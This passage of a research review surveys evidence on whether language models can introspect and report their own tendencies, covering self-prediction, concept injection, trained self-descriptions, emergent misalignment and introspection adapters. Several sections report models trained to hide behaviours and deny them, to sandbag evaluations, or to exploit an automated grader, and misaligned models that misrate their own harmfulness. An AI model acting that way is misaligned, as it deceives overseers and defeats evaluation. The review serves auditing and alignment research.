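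The objection to calling this introspection is that the model need not examine itself. It can answer the original prompt and then answer a spelling question about the result. Singh and colleagues accept that this self-simulation gives the model privileged access, because an observer cannot get the simulated reply from the prompt alone. But they deny that it shows that the model monitors its own processing.

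Self-simulation could still produce accurate reports, and they would stay up to date because a model whose behaviour had changed would simulate the new behaviour. But whether the access counts as privileged depends on what we allow the outsider to do. An outsider with only records of past replies is at a disadvantage, but one who can run the model can give it the original prompt and read the answer, which takes about as much computation as asking the hypothetical question. The model would then have no clear advantage under Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition, although they cite Binder's experiment as evidence of privileged access.

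Developers can run their own models, so they gain nothing by asking a model to predict its own short replies, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this point. The models it covers mostly failed to estimate what they would have decided in a counterfactual case, so the paper proposes letting a model submit that case to itself through its own API (the interface programs use to send it prompts).

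### Whether a model is just most similar to itself

Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so in a comparison between them, a model's answers might match its own behaviour best simply because the other model is less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove this advantage by including nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo-2 trained from different random starting points.

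They gave 21 open models pairs of sentences in which only one sentence is grammatical, along the lines of "The cats are asleep" and "The cats is asleep". They measured each model's preference in two ways. The direct measure is

log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

where P(S₁) and P(S₂) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences as pieces of text. For the prompted measure, they asked questions such as which sentence is better English and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should follow its own direct preferences more closely than those of a near-identical model.

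Even within a single model, the correlation between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Models' prompted preferences followed the direct preferences of similar models more closely than those of dissimilar ones, but there was no extra advantage when both measures came from the same model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a passage, had the same result. Some of its passages were nonsense, so they had no correct answer.

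These prompts are about English, though, not about the model. A model could answer them from what it has learned about grammar, as it would a trivia question, and it should do so even if it assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability. The researchers chose the task because linguists often treat people's judgements of this kind as evidence of their implicit knowledge. The result is good evidence that a model's ordinary answers about language don't simply report its own probabilities, but weaker evidence about whether a model can predict itself when asked, particularly after training. Binder's models were also poor at self-prediction before fine-tuning.

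Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) compared models without fine-tuning them in *Me, Myself, and π*. They asked models to predict, among other things, a particular one of the first ten words of their reply. Across all the tasks, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them (p = 0.021), but the comparison did not control for similarity between the models.

Naphade and colleagues also asked models to predict which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it at length. GPT-5.2's immediate forecasts were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers to the dilemmas were. The model therefore seems to have had access to something beyond its immediate answers. But the measure of closeness heavily penalises confident mistakes, so the forecasts might have scored better partly because they were more cautious.

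*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer predicted its behaviour better than an explanation by a model from another family that had given the same answer. This held for every model family in the study. Some of the advantage may come from a model's access to its own written reasoning, but Gemma 3 models, which don't reason in writing before they answer, also showed the advantage.

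Other comparisons found little or no advantage. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a stronger Qwen model could explain Llama's behaviour better than Llama could, although another pair of models showed an own-model advantage on one task. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), models predicted which considerations a model's forecasts would depend on, and were only about one percentage point better at this for their own forecasts than for another model's. When Blandfort and Pawar extended self-prediction training to dispositions, they found no broad improvement. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence on privileged access mixed, which seems right.

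### Explanations that keep up with behaviour

The most interesting recent evidence for privileged access comes from comparing a model with earlier versions of itself. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its response would change if they removed part of the prompt. In one task, the prompt was a multiple-choice question with a hint that the answer was A, and the model had to say what it would answer without the hint.

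The researchers took the correct explanations from the model's behaviour before training. But training also changes behaviour, so some of these explanations become false. Suppose the model originally answered A with the hint and B without it. The training data would then contain the explanation that removing the hint changes the answer to B. If the trained model answers B in both cases, that explanation is false, but a model that had only learned to imitate the training data would still give it.

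When the old and new explanations conflicted, the trained model more often gave the new one, which described its current behaviour. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The model gave the new explanation in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral verdicts on Reddit posts, and 63% for refusals. The verdicts could depend on whether the prompt told the story in the first or third person, and the refusals could depend on the user's stated role.

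Guo and colleagues got this coupling only when they also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. Without the penalty, the model's explanations matched its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. They think coupling depends on how well the training explanations fit the model's behaviour at each point in training. When they replaced some of the correct explanations with random wrong ones, the coupling survived with at least 70% correct but not with 60%. Yet it also survived when they used only explanations taken from Llama's behaviour, which matched Qwen's in 53% of cases. Some tests with different learning rates also went against their account, so the conditions for coupling are not yet clear.

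The coupling also extended to newly learned behaviour. The researchers taught the model arbitrary answers to nonsense questions while continuing to train it on explanations for ordinary questions only. The model then predicted with 90.5% accuracy how removing the hint would change its answers to the nonsense questions. A version that had never seen those questions predicted the changes no better than chance.

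Guo and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the network by copying activations from one prompt into another and measuring the effect on both the answer and the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation reuses the computation that produces the answer, much as self-simulation would.

These models reported when they were being sycophantic, which is closer to reporting a disposition than naming the second letter of "Fuji" is. But the model only had to say whether a particular hint affected a particular answer, not how often hints affect its answers. Guo and colleagues also trained and tested each model on only one kind of cue, and they did not repeat Binder's pushback test with a rival model.

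### Injected concepts

Self-prediction concerns what a model would say, but other researchers have tested whether models can report what is currently happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether the models could detect the change.

To represent a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. Lindsey then added the resulting list of numbers to the activations at one layer while the model answered a different prompt. This prompt explained that researchers could inject "thoughts" and asked whether the model detected one. A reply counted as a success only if it made sense, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept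 correctly.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, it never reported one. Weak injections often went unreported, and strong ones produced garbled text or obsessive talk about the concept. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting anything, then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

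To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. Explaining the experiment to the model seems to matter. When Lindsey asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 replies suggested that the model had detected the concept.

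Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 tended to call the word an accident. When Lindsey injected the matching concept into the model's activations for the text before that word, it tended to accept the word as intentional. Its answer thus depended partly on its earlier internal states, as a genuine report of intention should. But the experiment also shows that changing those states can produce a false report.

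The injection test has an advantage over the temperature test because an observer who sees only the prompt can't tell whether there has been an injection. Lindsey's results are therefore good evidence of privileged access, though that access is limited and unreliable.

### What the reports are sensitive to

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something has happened without detecting what it is. They repeated the concept-injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Llama reported up to 31.7% of injections and named the concept in at most 12.9% of trials.

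When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, those guesses should have been related to it instead.

The correct guesses may come from ordinary steering, since an injected concept makes a model more likely to talk about that concept whether or not it detects the injection. Lederman and Mahowald tested this by stopping the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but at many of the layers it mentioned the correct concept much less often. It also named correct concepts later in its replies than wrong ones, possibly because steering took time to move it away from wrong guesses such as "apple".

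Their controls cast some doubt on detection as well. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the layers where it did better, injection led it in 29% of trials to claim that it felt as though it had hands. It reported its own injections more often than that at the same layer, so the researchers conclude that some genuine detection remains.

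Some models may detect what concept was injected, not just that an injection occurred. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) covers six models that process images and text. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, named the injected concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under steering alone. Another, Qwen3-VL-8B, reported 61% of injections but named the concept in only 3.3% of trials, less often than it mentioned the concept under steering alone.

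Singh and colleagues ask whether the models are detecting an injection at all. In Lindsey's experiment, something unusual happens in every trial with an injection, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would get the same score. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and wanted to relate everything to it.

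Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they had to choose between an injection and no injection, but they often classified the obsessive prompts as injections too. That mistake is partly understandable, because the correct description wasn't among the options and the prompt does affect the model's activations. A better test added an option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama's accuracy was then close to chance and it chose injection too often, while Qwen was strongly biased toward answering that nothing had happened.

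Singh and colleagues couldn't test the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may be better at telling the two apart. In another of Lindsey's experiments, those models could often report an injected word while accurately copying the unrelated sentence they were reading. Still, a model's statement that someone has injected a thought may mean only that something about its current state is unusual.

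### The second-order condition

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in the strong sense requires second-order computation as well as privileged access. The report must come from an internal state that represents something about another of the model's internal states, such as that its answer came from a guess. By this standard, being able to reliably tell injections from odd prompts would not be enough.

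Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be very accurate, and it would use information that isn't in the prompt. But it responds to a large number the way another part of the network might respond to a French word, so calling it self-monitoring would add nothing to the explanation. Self-simulation fails the condition for a similar reason. The letter "u" comes from a representation of the word "Fuji", not of how the model arrived at it.

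Accuracy alone can't show whether a model meets the condition, and Singh and colleagues don't offer a definitive test. They would find the case stronger if a signal for abnormal processing responded to many kinds of abnormality, and to the abnormality itself, not just to a side effect such as unusually large activations. They would also find it stronger if the model used the signal for other purposes, such as deciding when to hedge. Lindsey similarly requires that the model register the fact about its own state before putting it into words, and acknowledges having only indirect evidence that this happens.

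The condition matters a great deal for claims that a model is aware of itself, but less for predicting behaviour, because a correct forecast is just as useful if it comes from self-simulation. The condition could still affect how far we should generalise from one success. We would learn nothing about the model's goals from a rule that detects large activations, however well it detected injections.

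### One pass and many

Each pass through the network produces probabilities for one token, so one pass can be enough to determine a one-word reply. The model may then be able to work out the word and report its second letter. An injected concept is likewise present in the activations while the model answers the question about it. In both cases, the information the model needs is in the network when it makes the report.

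In the animal example, a single pass gives probabilities for "cat", "bear" and "bat", which are the rates at which the model would give each reply to that one prompt. But a disposition such as giving up correct answers under pushback is a pattern across many prompts, so no single pass contains it. To measure it by self-simulation, a model would have to work through hundreds of questions internally, with a first answer, an objection and a second answer for each.

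A model that predicts its behavior by simulating only its immediate response could get the wrong result. In Lee's pushback experiment, OLMo-2 7B gave way to an objection only when it could write a full reply first, so this shortcut would lead it to predict that it never gives way.

If a model can't find the rate by simulating itself, it might forecast the rate from information about its own behavior that training stored in its weights. Or it might rely on general knowledge of how language models behave, which an outsider could have too.

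## Reporting tendencies acquired in training

Researchers test whether training can teach a model about its own behaviour by fine-tuning it to show a new tendency and then asking it about that tendency. They use the term "behavioural self-awareness" for a model's ability to describe a tendency that its training data showed but never described.

### Training a tendency without naming it

Jan Betley and colleagues gave the ability its name in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on choices between a guaranteed reward and a gamble for a larger one. Some models learned to take the gamble and others the guaranteed reward, but no training example said that the model liked or disliked risk. The researchers then asked about the tendency in a new conversation, where the model couldn't look back at its choices. In an example that Lindsey quotes, a model asked to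 describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries answered "Risk-seeking".

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the other settings. In one, a model learns to write insecure code and then has to report how secure its code is. In the other, it learns to steer a conversation so that the user says a particular word, such as "ring", and then has to report which word it is steering toward.

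In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) report that models described the tendencies they had acquired in training with significant accuracy. Anyone who had read the training data could have described them too, so this is weak evidence of privileged access. But it shows that a model can turn many examples of a behaviour into a general description without having the examples in its prompt. That could help a developer who doesn't know what a large set of training data has taught a model.

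Betley and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the tendency caused the report or the training data caused both separately. A model's ability to report a tendency also depends on how often it shows that tendency. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) cites evidence that this ability is severely limited when the model shows the behaviour only after a narrow trigger, such as a rare string of characters in the prompt.

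### Preferences that a model couldn't guess

A model can easily get a one-word answer such as "risk-seeking" right by luck. Plunkett and colleagues set a harder test by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices that depended on randomly chosen numbers, then asking the models to report them.

They invented 100 characters who each shop for one kind of thing. Macbeth, for example, is always choosing between two condos. The two options differ on five attributes, and each attribute has a random weight between −100 and 100. The character picks the option with the higher score:

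score = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of an attribute and xᵢ is its value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The models trained on 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in all, and never saw the weights.

Suppose that a character is choosing a flat (all the figures are invented):

| Attribute | Weight | Flat A | Flat B | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | −40 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 10 |
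| Natural light | 80 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 40 |
| Ceiling height | 20 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −30 |
| Distance from station | 60 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 10 |
| Rent | −20 | 0.6 | 0.4 | −30 |

Flat A scores 4 and flat B scores 72, so the character chooses B. Most people would want more space and a shorter walk to the station, but this character prefers the opposite. A model that relied on common sense would get those two weights wrong.

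A model might not learn the intended weights exactly, so Plunkett and colleagues first measured the weights it had learned. They had the model make 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to find the weights that best explained its choices. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute. They did not let it state a choice, so it had no choices of its own to infer the weights from. They did this ten times for each character and averaged the answers.

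Across all 500 weights, the reported and learned weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The last column of the example shows a report whose correlation would be similar, at 0.56, if the model had learned the weights exactly. The report correctly makes natural light the most important attribute, but it has the wrong sign for floor area and ceiling height.

The researchers also asked the original models, which had not trained on the choices, the same questions. Their reports correlated at only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models had learned. So the trained models were using something they had learned from the choices, and general knowledge of what people like can't explain their accuracy.

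The models were reporting how they choose on behalf of Macbeth, which is an odd kind of self-report, but the team has since found similar results when the models choose for themselves.

Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that the researchers know of for people reporting their own weights is about 0.80.

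The training also improved the models' reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. The researchers asked the models to choose for 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, and estimated the weights that the models already used. Training on reports for the original characters raised the correlation between these weights and the models' reports from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o, and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

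Common sense could explain much more of the accuracy here. A model might assume that Jean Valjean wants cheap cereal, then choose and report accordingly. Another model might make the same assumption, but this part of the experiment didn't test whether a second model could predict the first one's choices, as Binder and colleagues did. The gains show that training can make reports of existing preferences more accurate, but they don't show that the reports draw on privileged access.

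### What the model reads when it reports

An accurate report might come from the process that makes the model's choices, or training might have stored a separate self-description, such as "I like risk", that happens to be true. Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call the second possibility causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025), because training produces the correct report without going through the process that makes the choices.

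A stored self-description and a report that draws on the process behind the model's choices can look identical in a test that uses the same kind of choices as the training. But if later training makes a risk-seeking model cautious, the stored description might stay the same, while a report that draws on the process should change. Morris and Plunkett also point out that training can't supply a stored description for every new situation, and new situations are where developers would most like to rely on reports.

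In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models to look for the source of the reports. They trained Qwen3 models of several sizes on the choices alone. All the models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, began to report its new preferences accurately. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers can't explain.

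Even the largest model needed a lot of training before it reported accurately how it chose. After 1,000 steps, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. A model can therefore learn to choose as intended before it can report accurately how it chooses, and a developer who tested this one at step 1,000 would have misjudged what more training could do.

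Atkinson and colleagues also compared the internal workings of accurate and inaccurate reporters. They trained 32 pairs of models on the choices of a new character, with one model in each pair starting from the early version and the other from the late version. All the models chose well, but only those from the late version reported accurately. They then estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and, separately, to reporting. They compared the two sets of estimates by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the sets have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

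They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measuring how much of the training's effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect.

The location of the stored preferences also seems to matter. The late version of the 32B model stored them five or six layers closer to the input than the early version did. Qwen3-14B normally failed to report accurately, but it did much better when the researchers trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that preferences must be available early enough for the parts of the network that put things into words to use them.

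These results make a wholly separate self-description less likely, at least for the accurate reporters. But the shared parts might hold something like a list of weights that the model uses both to choose and to report. The model would then be reporting stored information about the character, not monitoring a choice in progress. Its report would still be a good source of information for a developer, since changing the list would change both the choices and the report. The two groups' similarity scores also overlap, so the method can't yet show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

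### One direction for choosing and describing

The change that produces a self-report can be very small. Bozoukov and colleagues trained models with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. Theirs was of the simplest kind, called rank 1, and they attached it to a single layer:

output = Wx + c(a · x)b

W is the layer's original weights, x is the incoming activations, and c is a fixed scale. Training adjusts only a and b, which are lists of numbers. Since a · x is a single number, the adapter can only add a multiple of b. A steering vector is even simpler, because it adds the same list of numbers whatever x is.

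Bozoukov and colleagues scored how often the models' answers correctly described the trained behaviour:

| | Risky choices | Insecure code | Getting the user to say "ring" | Getting the user to say "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-1 adapter on the best single layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| Larger adapter on every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Steering vector trained directly | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

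Atticus Wang, Joshua Engels and colleagues had already found the effect for risky choices in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025). Lindsey takes this result as a sign that models are aware of their tendencies at least partly through introspection, by a mechanism like the one that detects injected concepts.

A less demanding explanation, that the vector simply makes the idea of risk more prominent, fits just as well. If so, a model choosing between a gamble and a sure thing would lean toward the gamble. Asked whether it preferred risk or safety, one of the questions Bozoukov and colleagues used, it would lean toward "risk". Its report would match its choice, but the model would not need to detect anything about itself to produce either.

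The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly unrelated, and neither worked well in place of the other. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that self-awareness is specific to each domain. But the vectors would differ even if the model had a single way of reporting both tendencies, because they have to carry different information.

If one internal setting for risk governed both a model's choices and its self-description, changing that setting should change both. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, using four open models that had no special training in risk. They built steering vectors in several ways and measured how these changed the models' choices in two gambling games and answers to two questionnaires. They counted an effect only if it was well outside the range that random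 vectors produced.

Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people or personality types had a clear effect in 31 of 40 tests on the questionnaires and in none of the 40 tests on the games. Vectors built from a model's own choices in a game had a clear effect in all 16 tests on the games, but their effects on the questionnaires were weak and inconsistent. Only 7% of their effect on choices carried over from one game to the other.

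Vectors built from instructions such as "Take maximum risks" seemed to change both how a model described its risk-taking and how much risk it took in the games. But most of their effect on the games came from cues such as a preference for larger quantities. When the researchers removed these cues, only 32% of the effect remained. The researchers could also combine two vectors so that a model described itself as more cautious while taking more risks, or the reverse. This worked for 69% to 89% of the opposed combinations, depending on the model.

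These questionnaires ask about personality and everyday risks, while Betley and colleagues asked about the kind of choice the models had been trained on. The methods for building the vectors also differ, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of choices can apparently create a direction that affects both what a model chooses and how it describes itself, but the models Kocielnik and colleagues tested seem not to have started with one.

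### Models trained into broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a good test of self-report because the tendency is much broader than a preference for gambles, and developers would obviously want to know about it.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then tried to reverse the damage by retraining the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they gave the models prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and scored the worst of ten replies to each prompt. They also asked the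 models, in several question formats, whether they were harmless or harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the original models were close to 0 on each.

| Models | Harmfulness of replies | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on right answers | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After retraining on secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

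The self-ratings rose with the harm and fell when it was reversed. The rank correlation between the two was 0.79 across 15 models. A self-description stored during the first round of training could produce this pattern only if the second round changed it, which is possible because both rounds were fine-tuning. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that the models may simply have learned to describe themselves as misaligned.

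The trivia models' self-ratings also diverged from their behaviour during the reversal. After retraining, the ratings had fallen by more than three quarters, but the harmfulness of the models' replies had fallen by only about 40%. The gap came from the two smaller models, since the largest had recovered almost completely. A developer relying on the smaller models' self-ratings would have overestimated how well the retraining had worked.

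Another possible reason the trivia models called themselves harmful is that they had learned to give wrong answers. The original model answers "Are you harmless or harmful?" with "harmless", so a model that gave the opposite answer out of habit would appear self-aware. It would also stop calling itself harmful once it had learned to answer correctly again. This habit can't explain why self-ratings also rose, though by less, in the models trained on insecure code.

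Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the type of training data matters a great deal. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data, then showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more.

The models trained on risky financial advice, dangerous sports advice and bad medical advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The models trained on insecure code, bad security advice and bad legal advice chose the aligned system every time. Yet when each test question was asked ten times, these three models gave at least one harmful reply to 65%, 97% and 92% of the questions respectively, compared with 87% to 93% for the first three. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply.

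The models made similar mistakes when they had to pick out their own replies. The researchers paired each real reply, harmful or harmless, with an invented one of the opposite kind and asked the model which it would be more likely to write. The model trained on insecure code picked its own harmless replies 97% of the time but its own harmful ones only 14% of the time. The model trained on financial advice picked its own harmful replies 99% of the time but tended to choose the invented reply when its own was harmless.

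Weckauff and colleagues suggest that the models that call themselves misaligned may be playing a character. Training on reckless advice could make a model act like a malicious assistant, and such an assistant would describe itself as malicious. The report would then be accurate without the model using any information about its own behaviour. It isn't clear why the other three datasets would produce a character that does harm but describes itself as safe. Early analysis of the activations suggests that harmful behaviour and self-assessment are encoded in nearly unrelated directions, much as Kocielnik and colleagues found for risk.

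In another experiment, the researchers trained models to claim consciousness before training them on harmful advice. The models rated themselves as more misaligned than they would have without the consciousness training, but gave harmful replies about as often.

When asked to rate their own misalignment on a scale, the three models that chose the aligned description gave scores between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Someone who had the original model's ratings for comparison would have noticed the change, but asking only which kind of AI system the models were would have missed it in all three.

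### Introspection adapters

Ordinary questions often fail to bring out what a model has learned, so researchers have trained models to answer them better. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a single adapter that they could attach to many different versions of a model:

1. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a known behaviour, such as playing down fire risks or answering maths questions correctly only when given a password.
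2. They attached the same adapter to all the copies and trained it until each copy described its own behaviour in reply to general questions, such as whether it had any unusual characteristics.
3. They trained the adapter further on pairs of descriptions, rewarding the more accurate one, to discourage it from making behaviours up.
4. They attached it to new models with behaviours that it had not seen in training.

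Every copy gets the same adapter but has a different behaviour to describe, so the adapter has to use differences between the copies to produce the right descriptions.

The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as promoting one country's interests, that their makers had also trained not to confess. An AI agent that could question a model with the adapter attached, and then make ten guesses, identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter itself produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models (89%), but it also produced many other answers, and an auditor wouldn't know which one to believe.

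AuditBench's models had learned to hide what they do, so they can't show how well ordinary models report on themselves. Shenoy and colleagues provide a better comparison because they tested Qwen3 models that had no such training. Without an adapter, these models described their trained behaviour less than 10% of the time, and the larger ones did no better than the smaller ones. With an adapter, the rate was 37.7% for the smallest model and 77.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters.

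That is far below the 100% that Bozoukov and colleagues found for risky choices. The questions probably account for much of the difference. Choosing "risk" when the options are risk and safety is easier than naming an unusual behaviour in reply to an open question. Developers can ask directly about a tendency they already suspect, but they also want to learn about the ones they don't.

The adapters don't seem to add much knowledge of their own. Even adding a fixed list of numbers at one layer of Qwen3-14B made correct descriptions 2.38 times as common. Shenoy and colleagues take this as a sign that the model already had the information and needed only a small change to report it. Researchers have found the same kind of gap between what a model contains and what it reports in factual confidence, where a probe can often predict errors that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect.

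Attaching an adapter often makes models report behaviours that they don't have. In one test, models trained to underperform deliberately on evaluations reported doing so in 33.0% of their answers, but models with other hidden behaviours also reported it in 15.8% of theirs. Another model had learned dozens of ways to exploit flaws in an automated grader. With the adapter, it reported 16 of the 52 behaviours that the researchers looked for, up from two without it. It never reported trying to get high scores from the grader, which was the goal behind all these behaviours.

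Kutsyk and Zieliński tested a publicly released introspection adapter on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven of which had hidden behaviours. They counted a question as a success if at least one of five answers was correct. The adapter succeeded on 39% of questions on average, but its scores varied widely between models. It scored perfectly on a model that inserted French phrases into its replies and zero on a model that switched entirely to French. When it failed, it usually described some other behaviour with confidence.

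Their alternative is to train a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They record the model's activations on those data and on ordinary prompts, and take the average difference as a direction representing the learned behaviour. They then train the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers general questions about itself. This raised the success rate to 66% and reduced the share of answers that described a wrong behaviour from 59% to 29%.

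The reports seem to reflect what the model has learned to do, not just what was in its data. Kutsyk and Zieliński tested versions of the French-switching model from different stages of its training. When the model still rarely switched to French after the trigger, the success rate of its reports was at most 8%. Once it switched reliably, the rate was above 50%.

It is less clear that these should count as self-reports. The researchers find the direction themselves and make the model talk while that direction is active, which resembles using a probe with English output. The method may be a good way to audit a model, but it provides little evidence of what the model would tell someone who just asked.

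Shenoy and colleagues' adapters were also much less successful at describing behaviours that a model had before the adapter's training began. The adapter correctly described two behaviours 22% and 26% of the time when the researchers added them afterwards, but only 8% and 10% of the time when they were part of the starting model. Most of what developers want to know about a model concerns behaviours that were already in the starting model. Results without an adapter are no better. When Blandfort and Pawar asked models about tendencies that nobody had deliberately trained in, the answers had a correlation of only 0.04 with what the models did.

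## Stated preferences and revealed preferences

Developers don't usually set out to make a model prefer one charity to another, but models often give consistent answers when researchers ask which they prefer.

A stated preference is what a model says it prefers or values when asked. A revealed preference is one a researcher infers from what the model chooses or does. The terms come from economics, where people's survey answers often differ from the choices they make in real settings.

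Stated and revealed preferences can be hard to separate in a language model. When a model answers "Which do you prefer, A or B?", it both states a preference and makes a choice, although the choice has no consequences. Researchers disagree about how consequential a choice must be to reveal a preference.

### Stability, agreement and self-knowledge

A model's answers about its preferences can be stable, meaning that they stay much the same when researchers reword the question, and they can agree with the model's choices. Neither stability nor agreement means that the model knows what it prefers.

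Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found that models' stated values were fairly stable but predicted their choices poorly. They gave ten models a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The scores typically varied by about 9% with the wording of the instructions. The models then chose among courses of action for people who had asked for advice on Reddit, with each action representing a different value. The correlation between stated and chosen values averaged 0.32 for the models, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took both tests. Some gap is expected, because good advice depends on the asker's needs as well as the adviser's values.

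A model's stated preferences can also match its choices without the model knowing that it has a preference. Suppose a model says it prefers charity A to charity B and recommends A to donors, but describes its advice as neutral. That description is false, even though the model's stated preference matches its advice.

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found something close to the invented case in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. One of their five models tended to recommend the recipients it ranked highly. When it declined to give advice, it nearly always cited a need to stay neutral, but it declined more often when it ranked the recipients low. The match isn't exact, because the model may have been stating a rule instead of describing itself.

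Agreement is also weak evidence of self-knowledge because it can come from what a model has learned about the options. A model that has mostly read praise for one charity will tend to name that charity as its favourite and also to recommend it, and it needs no information about itself to do either. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect learned associations of this kind.

### From pairwise choices to a ranking

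Researchers usually measure preferences by asking a model to choose between two options at a time, then fitting a score to each option. A common method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives every option a strength s and assumes that

P(A over B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Suppose that a model chooses between writing a poem, fixing a bug and sorting a list, and that it faces each pair 20 times (the figures are invented):

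| Pair | Choices |
|---|---|
| Poem or bug | Poem 15, bug 5 |
| Bug or list | Bug 15, list 5 |
| Poem or list | Poem 18, list 2 |

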